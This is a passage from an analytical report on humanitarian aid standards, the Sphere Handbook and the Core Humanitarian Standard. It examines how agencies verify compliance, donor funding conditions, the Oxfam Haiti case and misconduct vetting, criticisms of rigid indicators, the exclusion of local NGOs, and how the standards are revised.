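The interviews do show that members could not explain what one option would give them that another would not. Several were disappointed with certification because they had expected advice. The auditors' job is to confirm whether an organisation complies, and the rules limit how much help they may give, so a report can point out a failure but offer little on how to fix it. KPMG recorded one description of certification as "costing more, but you get less". KPMG rated self-assessment high for learning and low for credibility, and certification high for credibility and at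 best medium for learning. These ratings were the consultants' judgements, not measurements, but they fit the design of the scheme. The Alliance's staff can coach an organisation through its self-assessment because they do not have to rule on the result.

Schofield, who had coordinated the project that led to the CHS, had found something similar the year before. Members told him that self-assessment was heavy and slow but worthwhile, and one valued it for getting colleagues across the organisation to agree on a common language for accountability. He thought it was too early to judge what difference the Alliance had made.

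The next review, *Improving the Accessibility of CHS Verification Scheme for National Actors* (2023), by the research group HERE Geneva, recorded more specific changes. Organisations reported that they had written missing policies, set up monitoring, and got departments talking to each other. Among those that had assessed themselves, over half the survey respondents saw improvements in policy and practice. HERE Geneva did not try to separate the effects of the three verification options or ask whether the changes would have happened anyway, and it collected no evidence on whether services improved. It cited two other writers on the CHS who questioned how much organisations learn from verification that they did not already know. If an agency already knows that its complaints system is weak, an audit could still help by adding a deadline and a public report.

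### The missing comparison

HQAI and the Alliance meant the 2024 study to be the first half of a larger one. They planned a survey and interviews, and a final report around June 2024 if they had the money and could find people to interview. No final report seems to have appeared, and HQAI's *News* page listed no impact study in November 2026. Continuing the study would now be harder, because auditors switched to the revised CHS in April 2025.

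The most useful comparison would be between an organisation's own score and an auditor's score for it at about the same time. HQAI may already have some of these pairs, since in 2018 it was asking organisations to assess themselves as the first stage of an audit. It used a different tool from the Alliance's, but the pairs would still show how far agencies and auditors disagree about the same evidence.

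A new option may produce more evidence. CHS Alliance's *Update of the Verification Scheme* (2025) describes an independently validated self-assessment, which would sit between self-assessment and a full audit. The organisation would score itself as before. An outside body would then review its quality controls and risks remotely, examine selected findings and check whether the organisation applied selected requirements in practice. The Alliance planned to start pilots in the second quarter of 2026. It designed the option as a cheaper step towards an audit, and donors said they would still give priority to certification. But if the validators record their own score for each requirement they check, the Alliance will be able to measure how much organisations overrate themselves, and whether organisations improve faster when an outsider checks their scores.

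## What made agencies comply, and what happened when they did not?

No law obliges an aid agency to follow Sphere or undergo a CHS audit. Agencies may comply because they want the respect of other aid workers, access to grants, membership of a network or a good public reputation. In 2004 donors gave them little financial reason to comply. Van Dyke and Waldman found that donors knew Sphere well and praised it, but that there were "no real rewards" for agencies that used it more and no particular consequences for those that ignored it. They thought donors were unlikely to make knowledge of Sphere a normal condition of funding. Several donors have since set a similar condition for the CHS, though not for Sphere's quantities of water and food.

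### Peers and the profession

Sphere's founders got agencies to care about the standards by involving them in the writing. More than 300 agencies took part, and the contributors' names fill twenty pages of the first edition. Everyone the evaluators interviewed about Sphere's origins saw this openness as a key to its success. An agency whose own water engineer had argued over the 15-litre figure would have found it hard to dismiss the figure as somebody else's rule.

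Aid professionals were also expected to know the Handbook. Columbia and Georgetown universities gave a copy to every student in their programmes on migration, and at least one recruiter in London asked job candidates about it. In the field, UN bodies, NGOs and governments urged agencies at coordination meetings to follow it. An agency that falls short of the standard, for example by supplying only eight litres of water per person a day, has to explain itself at these meetings to people it will see again the next week.

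Peer pressure works best on agencies that already care what other agencies think. An American NGO worker interviewed by the evaluators hoped common standards would stop "rogue NGOs" from surviving, but a rogue agency can stay away from the meetings where peers apply that pressure. Unqualified agencies still flew into Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, although the Sphere standards had been in print for over a decade.

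### What donors asked for in 2004

Of the government donors the evaluators looked at, the US disaster office came closest to having a rule. In its 1998 guidelines, it told applicants to state the standard of delivery for each objective, gave Sphere as an example, and asked them to justify any departure from an accepted international standard. Company regulators call this "comply or explain". The approach suited Sphere, which also lets agencies fall short if they say so openly.

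The British aid department and the European Commission's humanitarian office strongly recommended international standards and often cited Sphere, but neither required it. The UK Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC), through which large British charities raise money jointly after disasters, was stricter. Its 2003 policy handbook asked members for a "demonstrable commitment" to the principles of Sphere's charter and to achieving the Sphere and People In Aid standards. Members also had to be willing to let others evaluate them against those standards.

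Most of these rules applied to funding proposals, before any aid had arrived. One donor official said that applicants who used no guidelines "just need to explain why". The effect on funding was also hard to predict. One NGO worker in South Africa had seen Sphere increase funding for soap in Madagascar and reduce it for shelter in Sierra Leone.

### What donors ask for now

The CHS gave donors something they could check without visiting a camp, which was an auditor's report on the agency. CHS Alliance's *External Endorsement & Recognition of CHS and CHS Verification* (2026), a list dated 9 June, has 13 entries under donors that require or formally request the standard. These are the main ones:

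| Donor | What it requires or offers | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg's foreign ministry | Funds only certified organisations | Certification |
| Denmark's foreign ministry (partnerships from 2022) | Outside audit before funding | Certification or independent verification |
| Dutch Relief Alliance | Outside audit before funding | Certification or independent verification |
| UK Disasters Emergency Committee | Outside audit before funding | Certification or independent verification |
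| Irish Aid (Irish NGOs, 2023 to 2027) | Compliance with the CHS as a condition of eligibility | Any option, including a self-assessment in progress |
| Radiohjälpen, a Swedish charity fund | Certificate or equivalent proof of competence | Certification |
| Germany's foreign office | Shorter assessment of the agency | Any option |
| Swiss Solidarity | Shorter assessment of the agency | Any option |
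| European Commission's humanitarian office | Auditors may reuse HQAI's findings | Certification or independent verification |
| UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | Shorter checks before a grant | Certification |
| Sweden's foreign ministry | Pays up to 80% of the cost of certification | Certification |

About half of the donors on the list make the CHS a condition of funding. The others reduce paperwork for agencies that have already met it. This is a much weaker incentive, because an agency without an audit can still get the money by filling in more forms. The DEC has changed the most since 2003, from asking members to accept evaluation to requiring an outside audit for funding. No American donor is on the list, although the US disaster office had the firmest rule of the governments in 2004.

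Aid workers call the time-saving arrangement "passporting". In its *Passporting Procedure* (2025), written for its own members, the NGO network Alliance2015 defines passporting as accepting all or part of another body's assessment of a partner instead of carrying out one's own.

The UK adopted passporting for the CHS in February 2025. Under guidance from the FCDO (2025), the department that runs British aid, certified agencies can use their HQAI audit reports to meet "large parts" of the department's requirements, though they still go through its checks. The process is unchanged for all other agencies, including those that have chosen independent verification. According to HQAI's *One Audit, Multiple Uses*, the audit fully satisfies the department's criteria on preventing sexual exploitation, abuse and harassment.

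OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, plans to go further for its pooled funds, which combine money from several donors. It intends to run a pilot in which a CHS audit replaces its own assessment of an agency, subject to approval country by country. HQAI (2026) announced on 26 May that a joint analysis had found that CHS audits could fully or partly answer 90% of the questions in OCHA's assessments. The CHS Alliance had expected the pilot to begin in early 2026, but in late May OCHA was still describing it as a plan.

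### What an audited agency saves

Agencies that apply to many donors answer much the same questions many times, so they could save a lot by reusing one audit. In a case described in HQAI's *Due diligence efficiencies*, four European members of CARE, the international aid federation, needed an assessment to qualify for European Commission funding. Their CHS audits already covered about 80% of what the Commission wanted to know. HQAI assessed the rest in two to four weeks for each member, saving around 80% compared with a full external audit.

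HQAI sells both the audits and the service that reuses them, and the 80% figure excludes what CARE had already paid for its CHS audits. An agency with one donor might save nothing. HQAI estimates that its audits overlap with donors' own checks by 50% to 100%, so the benefit also depends on which donors an agency applies to. HQAI acknowledges that donors may resist because they worry about losing control over compliance and risk.

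The FCDO hopes passporting will lead more agencies to seek audits, but it's too early to tell whether it has. The number of organisations that had completed some form of verification rose from 171 to 194 during 2025, but that total includes self-assessments, which the FCDO does not accept. Passporting also doesn't reward agencies for doing better than the certificate requires, since an agency that barely qualifies saves as much paperwork as one with excellent scores.

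### Membership and certificates

The CHS Alliance requires its members to use one of the three verification options, according to the interim impact study of CHS verification by Meur, Morais and Fer (2024). Members seem to be slow to do so. *Accountability in Action* (2026), the Alliance's annual report for 2025, gives 280 members at the end of the year. In all, 194 organisations had completed a verification, 112 through self-assessment, 35 through independent verification and 47 through certification. Even if all 194 were members, 86 members had not completed any option. At most 38 of those had joined that year, so at least 48 had been members for longer.

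The condition is also easy to satisfy, since a self-assessment is enough. An agency that behaves badly after joining faces little penalty from the Alliance's complaints system. People must first complain to the agency. The Alliance then looks at how the agency handled the complaint and recommends improvements. In 2025 it received 20 complaints, rejected 12 as out of scope and processed eight. Its review of the cases found agencies that had not investigated properly, and people who had no safe way to report because they feared the consequences.

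HQAI can impose a harsher penalty by suspending a certificate, but only on the 47 certified organisations, fewer than a tenth of the number that have endorsed the CHS. Losing a certificate now has worse consequences for them than it once did. An agency that lost its certificate would no longer qualify for money from Luxembourg, would have to go back to the FCDO's full checks, and could no longer publicly call itself certified, a claim that agencies value. The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC, 2025) announced its certification on its website, noting that it could describe itself as certified until 2027 and promising to deal with any non-conformities the auditors had identified.

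A more valuable certificate gives an agency more reason both to fix its faults and to hide them from auditors. Oxfam's conduct in Haiti shows how strongly an agency can want to protect its reputation.

### Oxfam in Haiti

Few agencies had done more for humanitarian standards than Oxfam, which had helped to found and run Sphere and was one of the NGOs behind the 1994 Code of Conduct. The DEC's statement on the case, *Oxfam*, describes it as a long-standing member, so Oxfam was also subject to the DEC's requirement to commit to the Sphere and People In Aid standards.

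Those commitments covered much of what later went wrong. The 1994 code makes agencies accountable to the people they help and to their donors, and People In Aid's code deals with managing staff. Sphere was less useful here because its Handbook had no chapter on protection until 2011.

In 2011 a whistleblower made allegations about Oxfam staff working in Haiti after the earthquake. Oxfam investigated and identified four people who had used prostitutes or were suspected of it, according to ITV News' *Oxfam 'mismanaged' sexual abuse claims in wake of Haiti earthquake* (2019). Oxfam fired four staff and three resigned, according to Devex's news report *Oxfam*. Oxfam GB let the country director resign without a fuller investigation of his own conduct, and later said that its current rules would not permit this.

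Oxfam told the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, that it was investigating. Oxfam's report in August 2011 mentioned inappropriate sexual behaviour, bullying and intimidation of staff. It said there had been no allegations or evidence of abuse of the people Oxfam was helping. It did not mention possible sexual crimes against minors. The regulator said in 2018 that it would have handled the matter differently if it had known the full details.

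Those details reached the press in February 2018, and the Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 12 February. Its findings, published in June 2019, drew on more than 7,000 items of evidence. The Commission found that Oxfam had not properly followed up whether victims in Haiti were minors, had failed to report allegations of child abuse, and had appeared to treat senior staff more leniently than junior staff. It also found that Oxfam's resources for keeping people safe did not match the risks of its work from 2015 to 2017, when the CHS, with its commitment on complaints, was already in force.

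The penalties came from outside the system of voluntary codes. The Charity Commission issued an official warning and legally directed Oxfam GB's trustees to submit an action plan by 30 June 2019. The chief executive, Mark Goldring, and his deputy had resigned over the scandal, according to KFF's *England's Charity Commission Censures Oxfam GB For Mishandling Allegations Of Sexual Misconduct*, a digest of press reports. Even so, Devex's *What does the Charity Commission's official warning mean for Oxfam?* quoted experts and campaigners who thought the charity had got off lightly.

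A whistleblower, journalists and a regulator with legal powers exposed the misconduct. That is some evidence against relying on voluntary codes to catch serious abuse, though it is only one case, and nobody knows how many abuses agencies prevented by following their codes. The Commission's explanation of Oxfam's lack of candour is more troubling. It found no record of a cover-up, but it thought that a desire to protect the charity's reputation and its relationships with donors had at times influenced what Oxfam disclosed. Concern for reputation and donor relationships is supposed to make agencies follow the codes, but it can also lead an agency with something to hide to disclose less so that it looks compliant.

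Donors responded to the scandal by relying more on the codes. FCDO's *Safeguarding against sexual exploitation and abuse and sexual harassment (SEAH)* records that in October 2018 the UK and 21 other donors agreed on minimum standards. These required agencies to show that they followed the parts of the CHS on sexual exploitation and abuse, a set of UN inter-agency standards, or both. In July 2019 all 30 members of the OECD's committee of aid donors agreed a recommendation on the same subject. Donors now ask for more evidence than they did in 2011, but an auditor who sees an agency once a year is still less likely to learn of abuse than a colleague in the same office.

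### The Misconduct Disclosure Scheme

The Commission also found weaknesses in how Oxfam had vetted staff and checked references. Weak vetting is a problem for the whole sector, because someone who loses a job over sexual misconduct in one country can apply to another agency elsewhere. The Misconduct Disclosure Scheme has been in place since 2019 to prevent this. The CHS Alliance runs it with the Steering Committee for Humanitarian Response, the alliance of large international NGOs that helped found Sphere.

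Before hiring a candidate, an agency in the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme sends a standard form to the candidate's previous employers. The form has two questions, quoted in the scheme's *Implementation Data*: whether the employer found that the candidate committed sexual exploitation, abuse or harassment while working there, and whether the candidate is now under investigation for any of these. An employer that can't answer may say so and explain why, and the agency can then ask for more information. The agency decides for itself whether to hire the candidate.

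| Year | Recruitments | Requests to past employers | Replies | Applications rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,381 | 2,681 | 1,850 | 36 |
| 2020 | 11,014 | 7,795 | 5,817 | 39 |
| 2021 | 18,250 | 18,995 | 16,952 | 71 |
| 2022 | 29,273 | 57,065 | 51,247 | 88 |
| 2023 | 26,166 | 50,667 | 43,651 | 151 |
| Total | 87,084 | 137,203 | 119,517 | 385 |

Past employers answered 87% of the requests, up from 69% in the first year. Those that did not answer may have feared that a former employee would sue, but the scheme had recorded no upheld complaints or lawsuits by the end of 2023. Agencies rejected about one application for every 226 recruitments.

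By the end of 2025 the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme had 382 organisations, and agencies used it for more than 29,000 recruitments that year. CHS Alliance's web summary of the 2025 annual report gives totals of over 222,000 checks and 667 rejected applications. The report itself and the scheme's *Stopping perpetrators of sexual misconduct moving between organisations undetected* both give 677, so 667 is probably a slip. Each check is a request to one former employer, so the number of candidates checked is far lower. If 677 is right, agencies rejected 292 applications in 2024 and 2025 together, or about 146 a year, close to the figure for 2023.

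The effect can be counted because it happens at a single point in an agency's routine. A hiring manager receives a form, rejects the candidate because of it, and notes the reason. Without the form, the manager might not have learned of the candidate's record. Counting these rejections doesn't require estimating a baseline or finding a comparison group, as a researcher would have to do to show that Sphere saved lives.

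The scheme counts rejected applications, which isn't the same as counting abuse prevented. The annual report goes too far when it says the scheme stopped 677 "perpetrators" from moving undetected, because agencies also reject people when information is missing. Some of the 677 may have done nothing wrong, and others may have found work with an employer outside the scheme. The count also misses anyone who did not apply because they knew about the form. The scheme is good evidence that agencies changed how they hire, but the number of people it protected is unknown.

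It also depends on what former employers found out. The CHS Alliance runs a separate scheme in which 102 organisations report their cases of sexual exploitation, abuse and harassment in a common format. They substantiate only one case in three, and only half of those end in dismissal. An employer that never established what happened can truthfully answer no to the first question. Once the employee has left and the file is closed, it can also answer no to the second. Oxfam let its country director in Haiti resign without a fuller investigation, so he might have passed this check too.

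## Did the standards do harm or shut anyone out?

The more that donors and colleagues pressed agencies to follow the standards, the more it mattered whether the standards suited the place. In September 1998, three months before Sphere's trial edition came out, four French organisations wrote to its management committee with objections. They were Action contre la Faim, which works on hunger, the medical charities Médecins du Monde and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), and Groupe URD, which studies relief work. They feared that following the numbers blindly would suppress the imagination and flexibility that make a good aid worker. Others complained later that donors treated the minimums as maximums, that refugees ended up better off than their neighbours, and that large Western agencies had written rules that small local ones could not afford to follow.

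### Numbers made for refugee camps

Sphere's founders mostly had in mind refugee camps in hot, poor countries. A Canadian NGO worker told Van Dyke and Waldman that in Colombia an agency would install toilets, not dig latrines. The epidemiologists Spiegel and Salama, whom they quote, wrote in 2001 that the Balkan wars had cast doubt on using "developing country paradigms" in richer places. Even in Africa, camps were becoming less typical. At an early 1999 discussion summarised by the Washington think tank Carnegie (1999), one speaker said that agencies in Sierra Leone no longer worked mainly in camps, and that it was not clear the standards were universal.

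A number that doesn't fit the situation does harm only if agencies follow it anyway, and the evaluators found some that did. Besides the Angolan wells dug next to a river, they heard of several emergencies in which health authorities ran mass measles vaccination campaigns, as Sphere recommends, although enough children may already have been vaccinated. The most cited case is a supplementary feeding programme in south Sudan. Griekspoor and Collins argued in 2001 that money there was so limited and conditions so difficult that keeping to Sphere's levels meant feeding fewer people, and that a lower level would have saved more lives. An independent consultant in Turkey wrote that arguing about the standards had "distracted people from using their eyes and brains".

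The evaluators, Van Dyke and Waldman, thought much of the trouble came from people confusing standards with indicators. One interviewee in Geneva compared a standard to the 220 volts from a socket, and said nobody could be so rigid in an emergency. The evaluators answered that a Sphere standard on energy would only ask that everyone have enough fuel or power to live with dignity. The 220 volts would be an indicator, and in another place 110 volts or firewood might be right. Most people accepted this once an interviewer explained it, but they still felt the specific indicators worked as rules. The evaluators suggested replacing the numbers with questions that staff could ask to set their own. They also pointed out that most of the numbers came from older technical guidelines, some of which the critics themselves had published.

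Adapting the numbers to local conditions can also cause problems. In 2011 Sphere replaced its single death-rate threshold for an emergency with regional ones. Glasman gives these as 1.07 deaths per 10,000 people a day for sub-Saharan Africa and 0.03 for industrialised countries, and concludes that a catastrophe in Africa now has to kill 35 times as many people as one in Europe to count as a crisis. These figures can't be for deaths at all ages, because about nine in every thousand people in rich countries die in a normal year, which is already 0.25 per 10,000 a day. They are probably rates for children under five. His objection still holds, though, because a threshold based on the normal local death rate requires more deaths in a poor country before anyone calls the situation an emergency.

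The standards did lead to rigidity in some places, as feared, but the evidence is a handful of examples. The evaluators also saw NGOs find very inventive ways to reach the indicators, so nobody can say how common the problem was.

### What MSF objected to

Accounts differ on when MSF took part in Sphere and when it left, though it is often described as having rejected the project. The abstract of *Questionable accountability* (Tong, 2004) says that MSF decided not to go beyond helping to set the technical standards and indicators. By another account, it kept paying its share of the budget until 2000. The fullest record is *MSF position vis a vis the SPHERE Project* (Vila SanJuan, 2003), a letter from MSF's secretary-general to its field missions.

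The letter and Sphere's archives show that MSF left gradually. MSF helped to write the Handbook in 1997 and 1998, and in May 1998 its international office had a seat on the management committee, which received the French letter four months later. MSF then endorsed the standards, which were close to its own guidelines. It saw no point in joining Sphere's field training, because standards so similar to its own would not change its practice and it already ran its own courses. In October 2002 its executive committee decided to stay out of the Handbook's revision, and in March 2003 Vila SanJuan told the missions that the project was over for MSF. He also wrote that Sphere had "undoubtedly improved awareness" of the need for minimum standards of care.

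MSF's main objection, as Vila SanJuan put it, was that a book of technical standards encourages people to see relief as a technical service, when the hardest questions are about protection and politics. MSF's French section had faced those questions in the camps near Goma. It left in November 1994 because the people who had organised the genocide controlled the camps and were living off the aid, a problem that better technical standards would not have solved. It accused the agencies that stayed of complicity. The letter also argued that if agencies become good contractors, governments can pay them and neglect their own duty to protect people. The executive committee concluded that the answer to Sphere's problem was "political and not technical".

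As MSF had predicted, most of the aid workers in the survey took the Handbook for a technical manual. Sphere did not add principles on protection until 2011.

MSF was less accurate about funding. Vila SanJuan wrote that many donor governments had already made Sphere a condition of funding, but that same year the evaluators found none that strictly required it. He also warned that a donor could cancel support over a technical failure caused by circumstances, but neither he nor the evaluators give an example. The donors that later made a humanitarian standard a condition of funding chose the CHS, which doesn't specify how much water or food an agency must provide.

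### When a minimum becomes a maximum

A respondent from an American NGO told the evaluators that Sphere was no use when donors took it to mean "MAXIMUM standards", as had happened to the respondent's own agency. One comment in a survey of 581 people is weak evidence, but a donor official described the same practice to the evaluators and defended it. An NGO in Sierra Leone had complained that a donor was applying the guidelines too strictly and turning down proposals to do more. The official said the donor rejected the "luxury" model and could use Sphere's figures to spend less on each person and reach more people. A UN official in Geneva also thought agencies should not provide anything above the minimum.

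Griekspoor and Collins reasoned the same way about south Sudan. When the budget is fixed, giving each person less means helping more people. This argument led a donor in Sierra Leone to hold aid down to Sphere's level, and it led Griekspoor and Collins to want to go below that level in south Sudan. A single number cannot settle how much aid each person should get, because that depends on how much money there is and how many people need help.

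Whether a ceiling does harm also depends on whether the minimum is high enough. If a shortage of water even partly caused the higher death rates among young children in camps with less than 20 litres per person, then a donor that holds a long-established camp to 15 litres is saving money, and some children die as a result.

The risk grows when people keep using the Handbook after the emergency is over. Most people in Angola who knew Sphere found it just as useful in the transition to peace, and some respondents used it in ordinary development work. One of its health indicators is a death rate falling towards one per 10,000 people a day, which is two to three times the normal rate in most developing countries. That is a reasonable first goal for a camp with a cholera outbreak but far too modest for a country at peace. Van Dyke and Waldman blamed the Handbook's use in development work on the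 lack of a similar book for that work. A donor official also disliked this use and asked why development agencies had not written their own standards.

Some donors did turn the minimum into a maximum, since one of them said so. Nobody has counted how many.

### The people living next to the camp

Of the 434 survey respondents who knew Sphere, 189 (43.5%) had seen people receiving aid live better than local residents. Three quarters of the 189 had seen this in water and sanitation, nearly half in shelter or food, and about a third in health services or nutrition. The evaluators describe this only as a gap in living conditions, but the survey asked whether applying Sphere had led to it, so the respondents were blaming the standards at least partly. The question also covered any case they had ever seen, so the figure is weak evidence of how many camps were like this.

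An employee of a British NGO gave the example of a refugee camp in an area that has had no safe water for years and averages one water point per 2,000 people. Meeting Sphere's indicator of one per 250 would give the refugees eight times as many water points per person as the residents. The employee thought it unethical to insist on this instead of sharing the water more equally. Others had seen such inequality cause resentment. An Indonesian NGO worker reported that a jealous host community refused to cooperate with displaced people and gradually stopped cooperating with the relief agencies. A respondent in Albania said that the resentment had led to violence.

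In Tanzania the government said that refugees lived better than its own citizens, and aid workers tended to agree. One NGO had found more malnutrition outside the camps than inside. A local health centre that charged a small fee had to close because its patients went to the free clinics in the camps. The refugees disagreed that they were better off, mainly because they could not move freely.

Van Dyke and Waldman replied that the gap would very probably have been the same without Sphere, and that Waldman had seen it many times before Sphere existed. The Tanzanian case supports them. The food ration there was about two thirds of Sphere's figure, yet aid workers thought the refugees were better off than their neighbours. The health centre lost its patients because the camp clinics were free, not because those clinics met a Sphere indicator.

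But the reply rests mainly on one man's experience. It also fits badly with the view of three quarters of the same respondents, who thought Sphere had improved aid. If they were right, and the residents got nothing extra, Sphere must have widened the gap between residents and refugees.

The evaluators thought it more useful to ask what Sphere could do about the gap, but they found no agreement on the answer. One UN official in Geneva said that nobody should lower a minimum because the neighbours have less, and that agencies should help the neighbours too. A colleague preferred equal treatment, even if that meant aid below Sphere's level. Some agencies in Tanzania extended their work to local people, which left less money for the refugees. One NGO found a better arrangement by improving a local hospital for residents and using it to treat refugees who needed more care than the camp clinics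 could offer.

### Who counts as professional

*Humanitarianism Governed* makes the broader criticism that a code also settles who belongs to the field. It draws on archives and 77 interviews. In 41 of the interviews, with Sphere and NGO staff, people used the words "profession", "professionalism" or "professionalization" 107 times. Many of them contrasted Sphere with an older idea of aid as charity and good intentions. A Sphere trainer said that on field visits he first stands the office's Handbooks on their spines. If a copy falls open, he takes it that people have been using it. If the spine is unbroken, he concludes that the staff need more training, so an office that did good work without opening the Handbook would fail his test.

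The essay warns that judging agencies this way could squeeze out other kinds of humanitarian work, especially work that relies on judgement in the field or on solidarity with the people being helped. This did not happen to the best-known critics. By 2016 MSF had 21 branches and revenue of 1.5 billion. Groupe URD set up its own quality project in direct opposition to Sphere, with more emphasis on context and learning, and later became one of the CHS's joint owners. But MSF could ignore a standard that governments liked because it has a famous name and raises most of its money from private donors, and a small organisation that depends on grants cannot do the same.

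Small organisations also had little part in writing the rules. Van Dyke and Waldman found that local NGOs were only minimally involved at the start and that large northern ones had the strongest voices. Sphere tried to consult more widely. One manager wanted as much input from the South as from the North, and in March 1998 the team took its drafts to meetings in Africa, Asia and Europe. But its experts had to be able to communicate in English. In Harare, participants worried that the standards would make relations between Western and local NGOs paternalistic. In Bangkok, one participant called Sphere's view of gender issues "very Northern". Glasman found that the team almost always answered such objections by insisting that the norms had to be universal.

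Two years later Mihir Bhatt, of a disaster institute in India, wrote that many people in South Asia still saw Sphere as an outside, Western idea. Sphere later gave its Indian affiliate, Sphere India, a seat on its board. This was a real change, but it came after the original text was drafted. Standards can also reinforce a low opinion of local groups. In Angola, a foreign employee of an international NGO told the evaluators that Sphere was good only for "sophisticated international NGOs", because local ones often lacked capacity and education. Local staff did know less about Sphere, partly because nobody had given them the book.

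### The price of an audit

Anyone can use the Sphere Handbook without paying or asking permission, but a full audit to prove compliance with the CHS costs money. HERE Geneva reported in 2023 that audits cost between 25,000 and 75,000 Swiss francs, depending on their size and complexity. One organisation was quoted close to 70,000 and said the true cost was higher once it counted its own staff's time. A 2014 project to prepare for certification had recommended an average cost of no more than 10,000 per organisation, though HERE Geneva does not give the currency.

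The figures from late 2022 suggest that few national groups got through:

| Option | International members of the CHS Alliance | Local and national members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 40 | 8 | 50 |
| Independent verification | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Certification | 15 | 4 | 3 |

Of the 77 members that had completed an option, 14 (18%) were local or national. HERE Geneva does not break down the non-members this way, so they may include more local or national organisations.

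Local and national organisations faced other obstacles besides cost. Only about 60% of those that answered HERE Geneva's survey were familiar with the CHS, although the survey went mostly to the Alliance's own members, their partners and similar contacts. Several of those interviewed assumed they would fail an audit because they had too little money and lost staff to international agencies. Full members of the Alliance must also submit audited accounts every year and have a complaints system open to outsiders. HERE Geneva approached about 150 local and national NGOs, but few replied, and so few of them had been through an audit that it relied partly on what international partners and auditors thought local organisations needed.

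HQAI has had a subsidy fund since 2018 for organisations that cannot afford an audit, but many local and national NGOs did not know about it. One national organisation applied and was told to wait a year because the fund had already committed all its money. HQAI was also trying out group audits, remote work and local auditors to bring the price down, but it has little room to cut prices because it already depends on donors to cover its costs. Some informants thought audits are easier for small organisations, which may have a single policy covering every key point and usually work close to the people they serve.

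The cheapest way to take part is a self-assessment, which costs little apart from staff time, but several donors do not accept it. National groups that got a certificate seem to have gained from it. Two told HERE Geneva that they now had more respect and bargaining power with other NGOs. But this also means that groups that can't pay for an audit fall behind those that can.

In 2022 the CHS Alliance held seven online workshops for more than 300 representatives of national NGOs, and it reported that more national organisations were joining and starting self-assessments. But HERE Geneva gives no figure for their share of the membership, so it is not clear that national groups have more influence in the Alliance than before.

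Small groups have struggled to get recognition, as feared, at least for audits. There is less evidence that they have lost money as a result. The donors that required an audit when HERE Geneva was writing mostly funded international agencies, and its review does not document a local organisation that lost a grant for lack of one. The pooled funds run by OCHA matter more, because people in the sector see them as the main channel for money to national NGOs. OCHA's planned pilot would presumably not exclude groups without a CHS audit, since they could still go through its ordinary assessment. But large international agencies are the most likely to have an audit and so skip that assessment.

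## What does it take to keep a standard current and funded?

Only a new edition could correct most of the faults that critics found in the Sphere Handbook and the CHS. Sphere published editions in 2000, 2004, 2011 and 2018, and in its mid-term strategic review it expected to publish the next in 2028. The CHS went ten years before its first revision.

Long gaps between revisions leave the advice out of date. Between 2011 and 2018, cash payments went from a small part of aid to a normal way of delivering it, while agencies were still using a Handbook written before the change. But frequent revisions would be hard on users. Translators finished the Farsi version of the 2018 Handbook only in 2024, according to Sphere's annual report for that year, and seven more translations were still in progress. Local groups then need time to train staff and change their policies, which is why Sphere is wary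 of revising too often.

### How the revisions worked

Sphere (2019) reviewed how it had produced the 2018 edition of its Handbook. The work began with a user survey in March 2016. Sphere expected to adjust the 2011 text but ended up overhauling it. Each chapter had two or more authors, whose employers kept paying their salaries. Experts on fifteen themes, such as disability, cities and cash, advised all the authors. More than 500 specialists took part, almost all without charge. The first public draft drew over 2,500 comments in spring 2017, and the second brought the total to more than 4,500. Sphere then needed a third draft and had to extend the timetable. The Handbook came out in November 2018, two years and eight months after the survey.

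Sphere had no agreed rules for settling disagreements between authors and theme experts. The organisers told the experts to "be bold" at the first workshop, but many later felt the authors had ignored them, through lack of time, misunderstanding or resistance. Sphere concluded that everyone should have signed up to a set of principles at the start, and noted that the 2011 revision had needed the same thing. Sphere's board, which had the final say, approved the text in May 2018 but asked for a last edit of the water and health chapters because it found them too long and not focused enough on the emergency phase. The review concluded that authors should have had clearer guidance on length from the start. The office was also short of staff. The coordinator's job went from full-time to part-time after a few months, other staff kept changing, and the director was away at critical points in 2017.

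The CHS revision was quicker, at 22 months, and more formal. The three organisations that own the copyright, the CHS Alliance, Groupe URD and Sphere, ran the process with advice from an 11-person steering committee. CHS Alliance's *CHS Revision 2022-2023 governance* (2024) lists the committee's members, including Mihir Bhatt, who had reported South Asian doubts about Sphere in 2000. Two revision managers and a small writing group did the drafting. One of the managers, Aninia Nadig, had worked on the 2018 Handbook.

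Before drafting the new standard, the CHS team collected comments on the old text from more than 3,300 people in 80 countries in 2022, according to CHS Alliance's *Revising the Core Humanitarian Standard 2022-2023* (2024). Over 1,300 people commented on the draft in 2023. The team also met 257 community representatives in seven countries. Participants judged the draft against six criteria, including whether it was easier to understand, easier to measure and more likely to attract local organisations. Fifteen national organisations from Lebanon, Niger, Ethiopia and Bangladesh reviewed the requirements in detail and confirmed that they could meet them with reasonable effort and support.

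The criteria sometimes conflicted, so they could not settle every dispute. The draft had a separate section of general requirements for an organisation's systems. Many local and national groups liked this section because it made the standard less complicated for them. Others thought it repeated requirements found elsewhere and made the standard harder to measure. The writing group moved these requirements back into the nine commitments and made them specific enough to measure. It also cut the total number of requirements from 62 to 50, which gave small organisations a shorter list.

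Community representatives also changed the text. They cared a great deal about how agencies choose whom to help, and the final version now requires agencies to use fair and transparent criteria. Some also wanted stronger oversight of aid agencies, which new wording alone cannot provide.

### Moving to the new text

Sphere sets no deadline for adopting a new edition, so organisations can keep using an old one. The CHS needed a timetable because organisations hold certificates based on it. The revised standard came out on 21 March 2024. CHS Alliance's *The Updated CHS* dates the new verification framework to June, the guide for auditors and organisations to July, and the self-assessment guide to November.

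HQAI began using the 2024 text for first audits and renewals on 1 April 2025. Under HQAI's *Transition to CHS:2024* (2025), checks between renewals stay on the 2014 text. Since a certificate lasts three years, an agency that renewed in March 2025 can keep working to the old standard until 2028, four years after the new one appeared. Until then, two agencies certified against the CHS may have been audited against different versions.

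### Who runs the standards

Sphere and the CHS are the best-known humanitarian standards. Other groups have written handbooks on the same model for subjects such as livestock and child protection, and Sphere hosts a network of them, the Humanitarian Standards Partnership. *Governing Humanitarian Standards* (Stork, 2025) examines how seven of the nine international standards are run and paid for, drawing on six interviews from March and April 2025.

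| Standards for | First published | Who is in charge | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, food, shelter and health (Sphere) | 2000, after a 1998 trial | A Swiss association, with a board elected by about 60 organisations and some individuals | Full-time staff |
| Livestock | 2009 | A British charity with five trustees | Three consultants |
| Economic recovery | 2010 | Nobody; Sphere looks after the text | Volunteers who run an online forum |
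| Child protection | 2012 | A network of agencies with a steering committee | A secretariat, plus staff time from member agencies |
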